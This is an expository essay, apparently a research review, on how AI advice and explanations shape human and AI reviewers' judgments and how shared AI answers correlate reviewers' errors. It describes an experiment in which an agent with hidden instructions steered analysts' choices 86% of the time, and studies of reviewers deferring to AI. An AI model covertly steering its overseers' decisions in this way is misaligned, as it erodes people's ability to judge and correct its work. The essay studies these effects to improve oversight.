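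A 2025 revision of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analyses 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation than screeners working alone, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Both groups with AI screened better than the group without it, as measured against in-depth expert evaluations of the same entries. The rationales increased compliance but did not further improve screening quality, and they may have led screeners to reject more of the promising entries.

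If each entry deserved either to pass or to fail, this result gives a rough idea of how good the extra compliance was. Suppose the rationales changed the verdict on some entries, and the AI was right on a share p of them. Then

change in accuracy = share of verdicts changed × (2p − 1)

The change is zero when p is one half. Rationales that leave accuracy unchanged have therefore persuaded about as many screeners who were right as screeners who were wrong. However, Lane and colleagues could have missed a small gain or loss, and experts' evaluations are an imperfect guide to which projects would have succeeded. The effect on promising entries is also tentative, but it would matter a great deal if real, because entries that fail the first round are not reviewed again.

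Some screeners did seem to use the reasons to find errors. Lane and colleagues tracked mouse movements and found that screeners who engaged more with a recommendation to fail an entry on an objective criterion were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. But the researchers did not control how closely people looked, so these screeners may have looked more closely because they already disagreed.

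### Analysts whose agent took a side

Reviewers of a finished recommendation at least know what they are judging. People who work with an AI agent also make many smaller choices along the way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in October 2026. They asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused an outcome, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The board wanted to know whether to extend the programme to all farms or discontinue it. It had set a threshold of a 3% to 4% productivity gain but had not specified how to measure productivity. The analysts worked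 with Claude Code for about an hour.

Four choices had two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels and adjust for other differences |
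| Farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All member farms |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Extend the programme | Discontinue it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

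Analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Because the coin was fair, this difference converts directly into how often they followed the agent:

share of choices that followed the agent = ½ × (1 + 0.72) = 0.86

With no influence, the share would have been 50%. At 86%, the average analyst followed the agent on about 3.4 of the four choices.

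The agent's influence on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy their own estimate did not support, but this too could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

These weaker results do not show that the analysts kept control of the conclusion. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Because the coin flips had already shaped the estimate, an analyst could reason independently from the estimate to the recommendation and still make the one the flips had made more likely.

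#### How the agent prevailed

The agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one on 77% of decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study. On 39%, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and many probably had no opinion yet.

Having an opinion only partly protected analysts from being swayed by the agent. Of those who had taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 points more than when it agreed (about 7%).

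Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. According to the story model, people lose confidence in a story when they learn of another that fits equally well. These analysts rarely heard a second story, although one always existed.

#### Whose reasons the analysts gave

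When the researchers asked analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This looks like the first stage of a shared account, but it is weaker evidence that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. People normally justify a decision by giving reasons, without saying where they learned them. Someone who found a good argument in a textbook might not mention the textbook either. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded them or they just went along with it. KIberblick's headline, which translates as "Experts follow the agent without noticing", overstates the findings.

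The coin flips do show that the stated reasons explain little about why analysts chose one option over the other. Each analyst could defend the choice with a sound argument, but most would presumably have defended the opposite choice just as well if the coin had landed the other way. A manager reading the justifications would see competent reasoning and have no way of knowing this.

People's accounts of their own judgment were unreliable before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing listing prices the researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. An organisation that asks reviewers to write down their reasons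 may therefore get a plausible record without learning whether they judged independently.

#### How far the result applies

The 86% figure does not estimate how often analysts follow an ordinary agent. The hidden instructions amplified the agent's lean, and an agent without them might argue less firmly or mention the other option unprompted. The analysts also knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. They all worked on one task with synthetic data.

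Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, which left more room to choose analyses that suited the early results. This could matter for the borderline effects on the recommendation, but it is unlikely to have produced a 72-point difference.

Ordinary agents also favor some options over others. When the researchers ran the agent without the hidden instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Random choice would have produced any particular combination in about 3%. These runs don't show how strongly the agent would argue for its choices.

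Stating an opinion in the prompt may not change an agent's defaults much either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two coding agents data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Earlier work had found that researchers' beliefs about immigration were a major reason human teams reached different estimates from these data. Giving the agents an anti-immigration belief in the prompt barely moved their average estimate, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Some of their analytical choices changed, but not in the way human researchers' choices vary with their beliefs. Analysts who all defer to one such agent would tend to agree simply because they rely on the same agent.

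Following the agent may still have been a good decision overall. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, gives a median time of 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. It also says that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The comparison group had only 11 analysts, so these percentages correspond to about 3 of 50 and 6 of 11, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But these 11 had chosen to work without AI, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese report, so they may have differed from the others in skill or working habits.

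A second reviewer could find a coding mistake, but choosing yield per hectare is a judgment call, not an error. The study's results on such choices show that the agent settled questions the cooperative had hired an analyst to settle, but they can't show over-reliance in the usual sense. The experiment also had no group whose agent stated a preference without arguing for it, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the preference. Lane and colleagues did make that comparison and found that reasons mattered most for subjective criteria, which these choices resemble.

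### When explanations make checking cheaper

Defenders of explanations reply that an explanation helps when it makes the AI's output easier to check. In the earlier model of a reviewer's effort, checking an AI that is wrong 2.4% of the time was not quite worthwhile, so 24 errors per 1,000 outputs went uncaught.

Suppose the AI now points to the decisive evidence, which cuts the effort of a check to a fifth. Checking is then worthwhile at error rates above 0.5% rather than 2.5%, so the reviewer starts checking again and misses only about 5 errors. But the explanation may also make the AI seem more reliable. If the reviewer comes to believe that the AI is wrong less than 0.5% of the time, checking will still seem pointless and the reviewer will miss all 24 errors.

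In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI highlighted its proposed path, since following a marked path is much easier than solving the maze. The highlighting made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer unaided. Explanations that took more effort to understand were less useful, and people over-relied on the AI less when they could earn more for a right answer.

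An earlier experiment was more discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether product reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Its advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

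Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many explanations in earlier experiments did not make the AI's answers easier to check. This fits the product reviews, where the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it. People still had to read the whole review, because one with "wonderful" highlighted could still be negative. It might praise the packaging, for example, and then say that the lamp inside was broken. In the maze, by contrast, people could see that a path was wrong if it ran through a wall.

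Experiments with language models have found both effects. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people to answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Citations probably gave the law students who reviewed debt claims the same help.

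Arguments for both sides may help when no single source can settle a question. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 online workers judged factual claims. Those who read a model's explanation were faster than those who read search results and about as accurate overall, but they over-relied on the model when its explanation was wrong. Workers over-relied less when the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, but they still did not do significantly better than those with search results. Reading a second account can make people less convinced by the first, as it did for the mock jurors, without helping them work out which one is true.

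These results are compatible with Lane and colleagues' findings. In their study, the AI's rationales made no difference on objective criteria, where screeners could look for the relevant fact in the application. On subjective criteria, screeners had only a plausible argument and no quick way to test it.

### AI reviewers and accounts of the work

Organisations increasingly have one AI system review another's output, often with a procedural trace, an account of the steps the first system claims to have taken. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how these traces affect AI reviewers. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as price and service. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion. When it broke one, the models could always see a customer review that revealed the violation.

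The researchers varied only the trace. Some recommendations had no trace, while others had a short summary or a detailed walk-through of each criterion. The most elaborate trace also included a claim that the first system had double-checked the criterion that the wrong recommendations violated.

The AI reviewers caught 99.3% of the errors when they saw no trace and 100% when they saw the most elaborate one, and they named the right criterion in 98% of these catches. But they rejected more correct recommendations as the traces became more detailed. Each step up in detail raised the odds of a wrongful rejection by about 44%, and the most susceptible model's rate of wrongful rejection rose from 58% to 96%. In signal detection terms, the reviewers' decision criterion moved towards rejection, the opposite of the shift that occurs when a fluent explanation makes a person readier to accept.

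When the customer reviews had no labels showing which restaurant they described, about 60% of the models' false objections were that the evidence could not be connected to the recommendation. Adding labels removed that complaint and most of the effect, but some models still rejected more correct work when the trace was longer. The problem was concentrated in three models with publicly available weights, and two of Anthropic's models barely changed.

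The difference from human reviewers may come from the task as much as from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues told the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, and gave them a few short pieces of evidence to read. The result doesn't show that AI reviewers would catch errors the evidence doesn't reveal. AI judges can be easy to impress in other settings. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* found that they consistently preferred document analyses produced with structured reasoning steps, by 8% to 32% depending on the judge and the subject, while human experts were divided.

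### Explanations that reviewers can check

How much an explanation should reassure a reviewer depends on how often the AI could give an equally convincing one for a wrong answer. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is right, given a convincing explanation = prior odds × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives convincing explanations for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that the answer is right only from 80% to 81%. If the reviewer can check the explanation, and 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones pass the check, a pass raises the probability to 95% and a failure lowers it to 20%.

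The agent in the cooperative experiment could argue well for either option, so a good argument from it was almost no evidence of which option was better. The table sorts common explanations by what a reviewer can verify.

| Explanation | What the reviewer can check | What the reviewer has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation with its location | Whether the source contains the passage | That nothing elsewhere contradicts it |
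| Calculation or program code | Each step, or the result of running it again | That the data and method suit the question |
| Marked region of an image | Whether the region shows the problem | That nothing important lies outside it |
| Account of the steps taken | Steps that left a record | That the AI carried out the others properly |
| Reasons for a judgment call | How the result changes under another option | That these reasons outweigh the reasons against |
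| Appeal to what is typical | Little, without outside data | That the pattern exists and applies to this case |

Even the explanations that are easiest to check show reviewers only what the AI selected. In the insurance example, the reviewer could confirm from the file that the report was late, but nothing in the AI's explanation would prompt them to ask about the holiday. Reviewers can quickly check whether the AI invented a quotation, but they have to read the rest of the document to find out whether it left out a relevant passage.

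An agent can make some judgment calls easier to check by showing their consequences. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under other choices. The cooperative's four analytical choices allow 16 versions of the analysis, and an agent could run them all. If the programme cleared the board's threshold in 15 of them, the analyst would have little reason to worry about which arguments had been persuasive. If it cleared the threshold in only 8, the recommendation would depend on the choices, and the analyst would have to explain to the board why one version suits the cooperative better than another.

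## Do several reviewers catch more than one?

An organisation worried that an AI's argument will sway a lone reviewer can ask several people to check the same output. Supporters of human review expect each extra person to catch some errors the others missed, which is the reasoning behind the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches. But extra reviewers help only if they miss different errors, and people who have all read the same AI answer may miss the same ones.

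### How reviewers' errors become linked

Suppose five engineers check an AI-written bridge inspection report that wrongly describes a cracked weld as sound. Their misses will overlap a little even if they never influence one another, because a faint crack is hard for anyone to see. They will probably overlap more if all five read "sound" before they look at the photographs. Seeing who has already signed the report, or discussing it with one another, can increase the overlap further.

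An organisation can remove one of these influences and leave the others in place. Five engineers in separate rooms can't copy one another, but they all still see the same AI answer. Giving each engineer a separate agent may not help, because an agent tends to make the same choices on every run.

#### Copying earlier verdicts

Seeing earlier signatures can mislead even sensible people. Suppose "sound" and "cracked" are equally likely, each engineer's private judgment is right 70% of the time, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. The first engineer has only private judgment to go on. If the second gives the same verdict, the third does best to follow them, even if the photographs seem to show otherwise. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, so signatures from the third onward add no information. Economists call this an information cascade.

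The first two engineers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, the next engineer is in the same position as the first. The cascade therefore settles on the wrong verdict in about 16% of cases (9 ÷ 58), however many engineers sign. If 21 engineers voted without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

An AI's answer can start a cascade before anyone has reviewed it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the odds in favour of its answer are 9 to 1, while one engineer's doubt counts against it by only 2.3 to 1, so an engineer with doubts should still sign. But if three engineers privately had doubts, those doubts together would count against the answer by 12.7 to 1, enough to overturn it. Each engineer has good reason to defer, but when they all do, the group loses the evidence that would have corrected the error.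 Someone who gives the AI too little weight, as many radiologists did in an earlier experiment, may do worse individually but give colleagues useful information.

#### Going along with the group

People also agree with a group when they have reason to know better. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, distinguish informational conformity, where people assume the others are more likely to be right, from normative conformity, where they want to fit in. They cite Solomon Asch's experiment, in which everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question. Participants went along with it in 37% of trials on average. A cascade can form without social pressure, because its members are only drawing conclusions from what others did.

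#### Facts that only one person knows

Discussion could repair this by bringing out people's reasons, but groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Part of the explanation is simple probability. If k people know a fact and each has a chance p of mentioning it, then

chance that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each engineer has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all five know comes up 83% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. All five have read the AI's description of the weld, so if only one noticed the crack, the group is much more likely to discuss the description than the crack.

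### The effective number of reviewers

Statisticians can express the cost of shared errors as a smaller number of independent reviewers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the error correlation between any two of them. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each reviewer's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v ÷ n. Correlation between the errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally precise.

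Five reviewers with a correlation (r) of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r.

| Error correlation | 2 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 20 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
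| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Suppose five teachers mark an essay, and each teacher's mark is typically about 10 points too high or too low. The average of the five marks would typically miss the fair mark by about 4.5 points if the teachers' errors were independent, and by about 7.7 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If an AI gives every essay 10 marks too many and each teacher moves halfway towards the AI's mark, the teachers' average will be 5 marks too high, however many teachers there are.

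### Majority votes and vetoes

Most oversight ends in a verdict rather than an average, and how often a vote will be wrong can't be calculated from the effective number alone, because it depends on the voting rule and on how the errors cluster. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 30% of errors and wrongly objects to 10% of correct outputs. The table compares reviewers whose verdicts are unrelated with reviewers who give one shared verdict on half of all outputs, as if only one of them had judged. The shared verdicts produce an error correlation of 0.5.

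| Rule | Errors missed, unrelated verdicts | Errors missed, correlation 0.5 | Correct outputs blocked, unrelated verdicts | Correct outputs blocked, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five must object | 16% | 23% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Any one of five can block | 0.2% | 15% | 41% | 25% |

Letting any one reviewer block an output gives excellent protection when the reviewers are independent. Sharing verdicts removes most of that protection, but it also reduces false objections.

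A majority vote can do worse than one reviewer. Suppose half of the errors are obvious to everyone, and each of five reviewers independently misses 60% of the other half. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.43. But most of the five usually miss a hard error, so the majority vote misses 34% of all errors. The effective number of reviewers is 1.8, so anyone relying on that figure would wrongly expect a vote to help.

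Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors in 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Repeated votes by the same model were nearly identical, and models from different families also shared many errors. Li and Hai calculated that if each judge is 80% accurate and errors are shared at the levels they measured, even a committee with unlimited voters would have an error rate 21% to 90% as high as a single judge's.

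They then chose how many approvals to require, using half of the test items to set the rule and the other half to test it. Simple majority voting had a loss of 60.25, a measure that combines false approvals and false rejections. Setting the threshold by how serious each mistake was, while treating the judges as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for correlations between the judges reduced it to 50.77. Most of the reduction therefore came from weighting the two mistakes by their seriousness. The voters were AI judges, so the numbers may not carry over to people.

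Li and Hai also point out that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote. Suppose five reviewers judge good outputs independently and each approves 90% of them, but on bad outputs they share one verdict half the time, perhaps because the AI's mistake is persuasive. All five approve 59% of good outputs and 15% of bad ones, so a unanimous vote multiplies the odds that an output is good by about 4. Exactly four approve 33% of good outputs and only 1.4% of bad ones, so a four-to-one vote multiplies those odds by about 23. The split vote is stronger evidence because the lone objection shows that the reviewers weren't all repeating the same verdict.

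### Two people in the cockpit

Airliners normally have two pilots, partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were no better than people working alone at avoiding automation bias. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions when other information contradicted them.

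In Skitka's earlier experiment, students working alone with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce. Two such students watching the gauges independently would have missed about 17% if either could respond. For a crew to do no better than one person, its members must either miss nearly the same events or fail to act when only one of them notices. The comparison between crews and individuals doesn't show which explanation is right, and finding no difference doesn't rule out a small benefit.

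Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Unlike a wrong instruction, an unannounced event gives a trained person no cue to check. The same researchers studied professional pilots in parallel and reported in 2001 that the bias persisted in their crews too, despite improved displays and explicit training to verify the automation's actions.

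### Groups that discuss an AI's prediction

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals on a harder judgment. They recruited 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each case listed eight facts about the defendant, such as age, earlier offences and current charge, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used. Some participants decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom until their group agreed.

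Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, both when it was right (less under-reliance) and when it was wrong (more over-reliance). Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of individuals. Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong prediction, and their accuracy varied less across defendants of different races.

In the chat logs, some members took the AI's prediction as the starting point for their own, and some groups used it to settle disagreements, which may explain how the AI gained influence. Using the AI to settle disagreements can make two reviewers worse than one at catching its errors. Suppose each of two independent reviewers would catch 70% of the AI's errors, and they accept the AI's answer whenever they disagree. They then catch an error only if both notice it, which happens 49% of the time. However, if each would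 reject 10% of the AI's correct answers, together they reject only 1%. Under the EU's two-person rule, by contrast, a disagreement blocks the match.

In this experiment, having members with more varied styles of thinking made groups rely on the AI less, but it did not make them more accurate or better at recognising which predictions were wrong.

### A colleague's opinion beside the AI's

Showing people a colleague's verdict had the opposite effect. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin asked online workers to judge whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI gave an answer for each review and was right on 15. In the first experiment, which had 428 participants, some also saw the verdict of another worker who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer.

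Even when these colleagues usually agreed with the AI, their opinions reduced over-reliance by 12.0 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6.1. Whether that trade improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If a is the AI's accuracy, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × 12.0 − a × 6.1 percentage points

With an AI that is right 75% of the time, as in this study, accuracy would fall by about 1.6 points, but Lu and colleagues found no significant change. If the same effects held for an AI that is right 95% of the time, accuracy would fall by about 5 points, and second opinions would be worthwhile only if missing an error did at least about ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. Second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than 66% of the time.

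However, the colleagues were not very good at the task. The published agreement rates imply that those who agreed with the AI most were right on about 72% of the film reviews, and those who agreed least were right on about 42%, which is worse than guessing. Yet the least accurate colleagues reduced over-reliance the most. Participants seem to have become more suspicious of the AI in general, without learning which answers to doubt. Better-informed colleagues might reduce over-reliance while leading participants to reject fewer correct answers.

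In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the extra opinion came from another AI. The label made no significant difference to their reliance. In a third, with 336 people, some participants could ask to see a colleague's opinion, but most never did. Among the 31 who did ask and whose colleagues usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people who had no such option. Their under-reliance did not rise significantly. But people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful to begin with, and the researchers could match them with others only on characteristics such as age, education and score on a short reasoning test.

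The results may differ from those of Chiang and colleagues because of who had seen the AI's answer. Lu and colleagues displayed the opinions of people who had never seen it and so judged independently of it, whereas every member of Chiang and colleagues' groups had seen it. This explanation fits the idea that a shared AI links reviewers' errors, but the tasks also differed, and only one of the experiments involved discussion.

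### Several AIs that agree

Reviewers can increasingly consult several AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba asked 260 people in Japan to make 50 predictions each, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each AI was right in 70% of cases. Participants answered first, read the AIs' predictions and reasons, and then gave a final answer.

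Three AIs helped more than one AI did on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs mattered more than their number. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from the majority of a three-AI panel.

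| Task | Gave up a right answer, all three AIs wrong | Gave up a right answer, two of three wrong | Corrected a wrong answer, all three AIs right | Corrected a wrong answer, two of three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

When one AI disagreed with the rest, people abandoned right answers about half as often, but they were also much less likely to correct wrong ones. Following a unanimous panel is reasonable if its members are independent, but these AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement deserved less weight than it seemed to. When five AIs split three to two, people's final answers were not significantly better than their first ones.

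In a second study, with 88 more people, Tsuchiya and Baba presented the three AIs in a more human way. On average, this did not increase the pressure to conform. Some participants in the first study, however, said they felt they had to go along with a majority even though it consisted of programs.

Using several AIs in place of human reviewers raises the same problem. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that the scores AI reviewers gave to scientific papers had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. We can't put 0.49 straight into the formula for the effective number, because good reviewers should agree somewhat when some papers are better than others. But the low correlation with human scores suggests the AI reviewers shared tastes or mistakes that people did not.

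### Reviewers who see the same AI findings

Two small observations from 2026 suggest that human reviewers' judgments also become more alike when they start from the same AI's work. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, gave four researchers the same AI-written critique of a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference. The critique contained no score. The four rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

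Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored everyone near the borderline. However, they chose this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, and four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without the AI. Only two of the four consulted the paper. Nobody knows what score the paper deserved, so the closer agreement could be an improvement or a loss.

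The other observation involves more cases. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company reviews AI-generated video advertisements. An AI judge flags scenes where the product looks wrong, such as a suitcase with a misplaced wheel, and reviewers accept or reject each finding. On the same 60 advertisements, reviewers who could see the findings marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who could not see them marked an average of 26%.

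Reviewers also marked scenes at more similar rates when they could see the findings. With the findings hidden, one of the two reviewers marked 19% of scenes, which implies that the other marked about a third. Two weeks earlier, with the findings visible, the first reviewer had marked 59% of scenes in advertisements that colleagues had also reviewed, close to the colleagues' 64%. Reviewers rarely noticed the same unflagged problem. When several people had reviewed a scene, only one of them marked the problem in 90% of cases where the judge had not flagged it, compared with 12% where it had.

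Reviewers accepted 75% of the product findings, although only 46% of the judge's flags were right on a separate set of scenes. This gap could reflect over-reliance, but the review round probably contained more faulty scenes, since the judge flagged 70% of scenes there and 47% in the separate set. If the judge catches 90% of faults and flags sound scenes at the same rate in both sets, more than 80% of its flags in the round were right, and reviewers accepted slightly too few. If the judge flagged more scenes in the round only because it raised more false alarms, reviewers accepted too many.

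Accepting a finding also copied it into the reviewer's answer, so some of the agreement came from the design of the form. Agarwaal and colleagues had no independent labels for the round and say they can't tell how many of the extra marks were correct. The findings made reviewers' answers more alike, but perhaps by showing everyone real faults.

### When discussion brings out private evidence

Optimists can reply that people who only vote or sign never get to explain what they noticed. If one engineer can point to the crack, the other four can look at the photograph and change their minds. In the example of five independent reviewers who each miss 30% of errors, a group that always accepts an error once a member demonstrates it would miss only 0.2%, the same as if any one reviewer could block the output. The group would also avoid most of the 41% false-objection rate, because colleagues could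 check objections and dismiss the false ones.

Discussion works only if someone has noticed the error. When all five engineers have accepted the AI's description, none of them has an objection to raise. If they share one verdict half the time, even a perfect discussion will miss 15% of the errors. Anyone who has noticed the error must also speak up, and many people don't. In the hiring experiment, groups without help mentioned fewer than two of the six private facts about the best candidate.

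Colleagues must then recognise that the objection is right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AI agents solving mathematics problems. When most agents gave a wrong answer but at least one was right, a majority vote was always wrong. A model that compared the competing arguments at the step where they diverged found the right answer in 65% of these cases on school-level problems and 82% on competition problems. Across all the questions in the main tests, the gain over majority voting was about 3 percentage points.

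Mathematics suits this method because people can usually show that a step is faulty. Chiang and colleagues' groups had to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, so a member could argue that the AI was wrong, but no one could prove it from the file. Groups are therefore more likely to fall back on the majority or the AI when the question calls for judgment.

Discussion may also leave people less time to study the evidence. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked eight small groups and 12 individuals to decide whether a public agency should use an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. Groups used explanations of the system to build a shared understanding and to find arguments on both sides. Individuals studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but missed having someone to talk to. These results suggest a trade-off,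 but the study had too few participants to establish its size.

The evidence supports having reviewers discuss a case mainly when they have first examined it separately, someone has found a specific fault, and the others can verify it. Checking whether a contract was misquoted fits these conditions well, unlike agreeing on whether an applicant seems promising.

### Measuring how much a common AI links errors

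The experiments so far have not measured the most important quantity, the correlation between reviewers' errors with and without a shared AI. To measure it, researchers would give reviewers the same outputs, some with known errors, and randomly assign each reviewer to work alone either with or without the AI's answer. For each pair of reviewers in the same condition, they would count how often one or both missed an error, and how often one or both objected to a correct output. Further groups could see one another's verdicts or discuss the cases, which would show how much each kind of contact adds to the effect of the shared answer.

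They would have to report the miss rate along with the correlation. Suppose reviewers without the AI's answer miss 30% of errors, with a correlation of 0.2. By the two-reviewer formula, 13.2% of errors get past both members of a pair. If the AI's answer came with checkable evidence that cut each reviewer's miss rate to 20%, only 12% would get past both, even if the correlation rose to 0.5. If the AI raised the correlation to 0.5 but left the miss rate at 30%, 19.5% would get past both. A shared AI can therefore make reviewers' misses more correlated and still reduce the share of errors that get past both. By the usual approximation for comparing two correlations, distinguishing a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.5 would take about 130 errors in each condition, each judged by a separate pair.

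Agarwaal and colleagues have already published much of the data for a first attempt. Their reviewers judged the same 280 scenes with the AI's findings visible and with them hidden. If people who had seen neither the findings nor the reviewers' marks labelled those scenes, anyone could calculate how often reviewers made the same mistakes in each condition. The estimate without AI would rest on only two reviewers, one of whom had already seen the advertisements, but it would begin to show whether reviewers agreed because they made the same errors or because the faults were real.

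## Which ways of organising review keep judgments independent?

An organisation whose reviewers all read the same AI answer can change when they read it, how much of it they see, or how their verdicts are combined. Each change has a drawback, usually that reviewers spend more time or lose some of the benefit of good advice. Few experimenters have measured whether such changes make reviewers' errors less alike, so most of the evidence concerns how often people accept wrong AI answers.

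### Before the reviewer sees the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. A system might withhold its answer until the reviewer has recorded one, or make the reviewer wait for it. In an early test with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) found that three forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with two simple kinds of AI explanation. But people rated the most effective designs worst, and the designs mostly helped people who enjoy mental effort.

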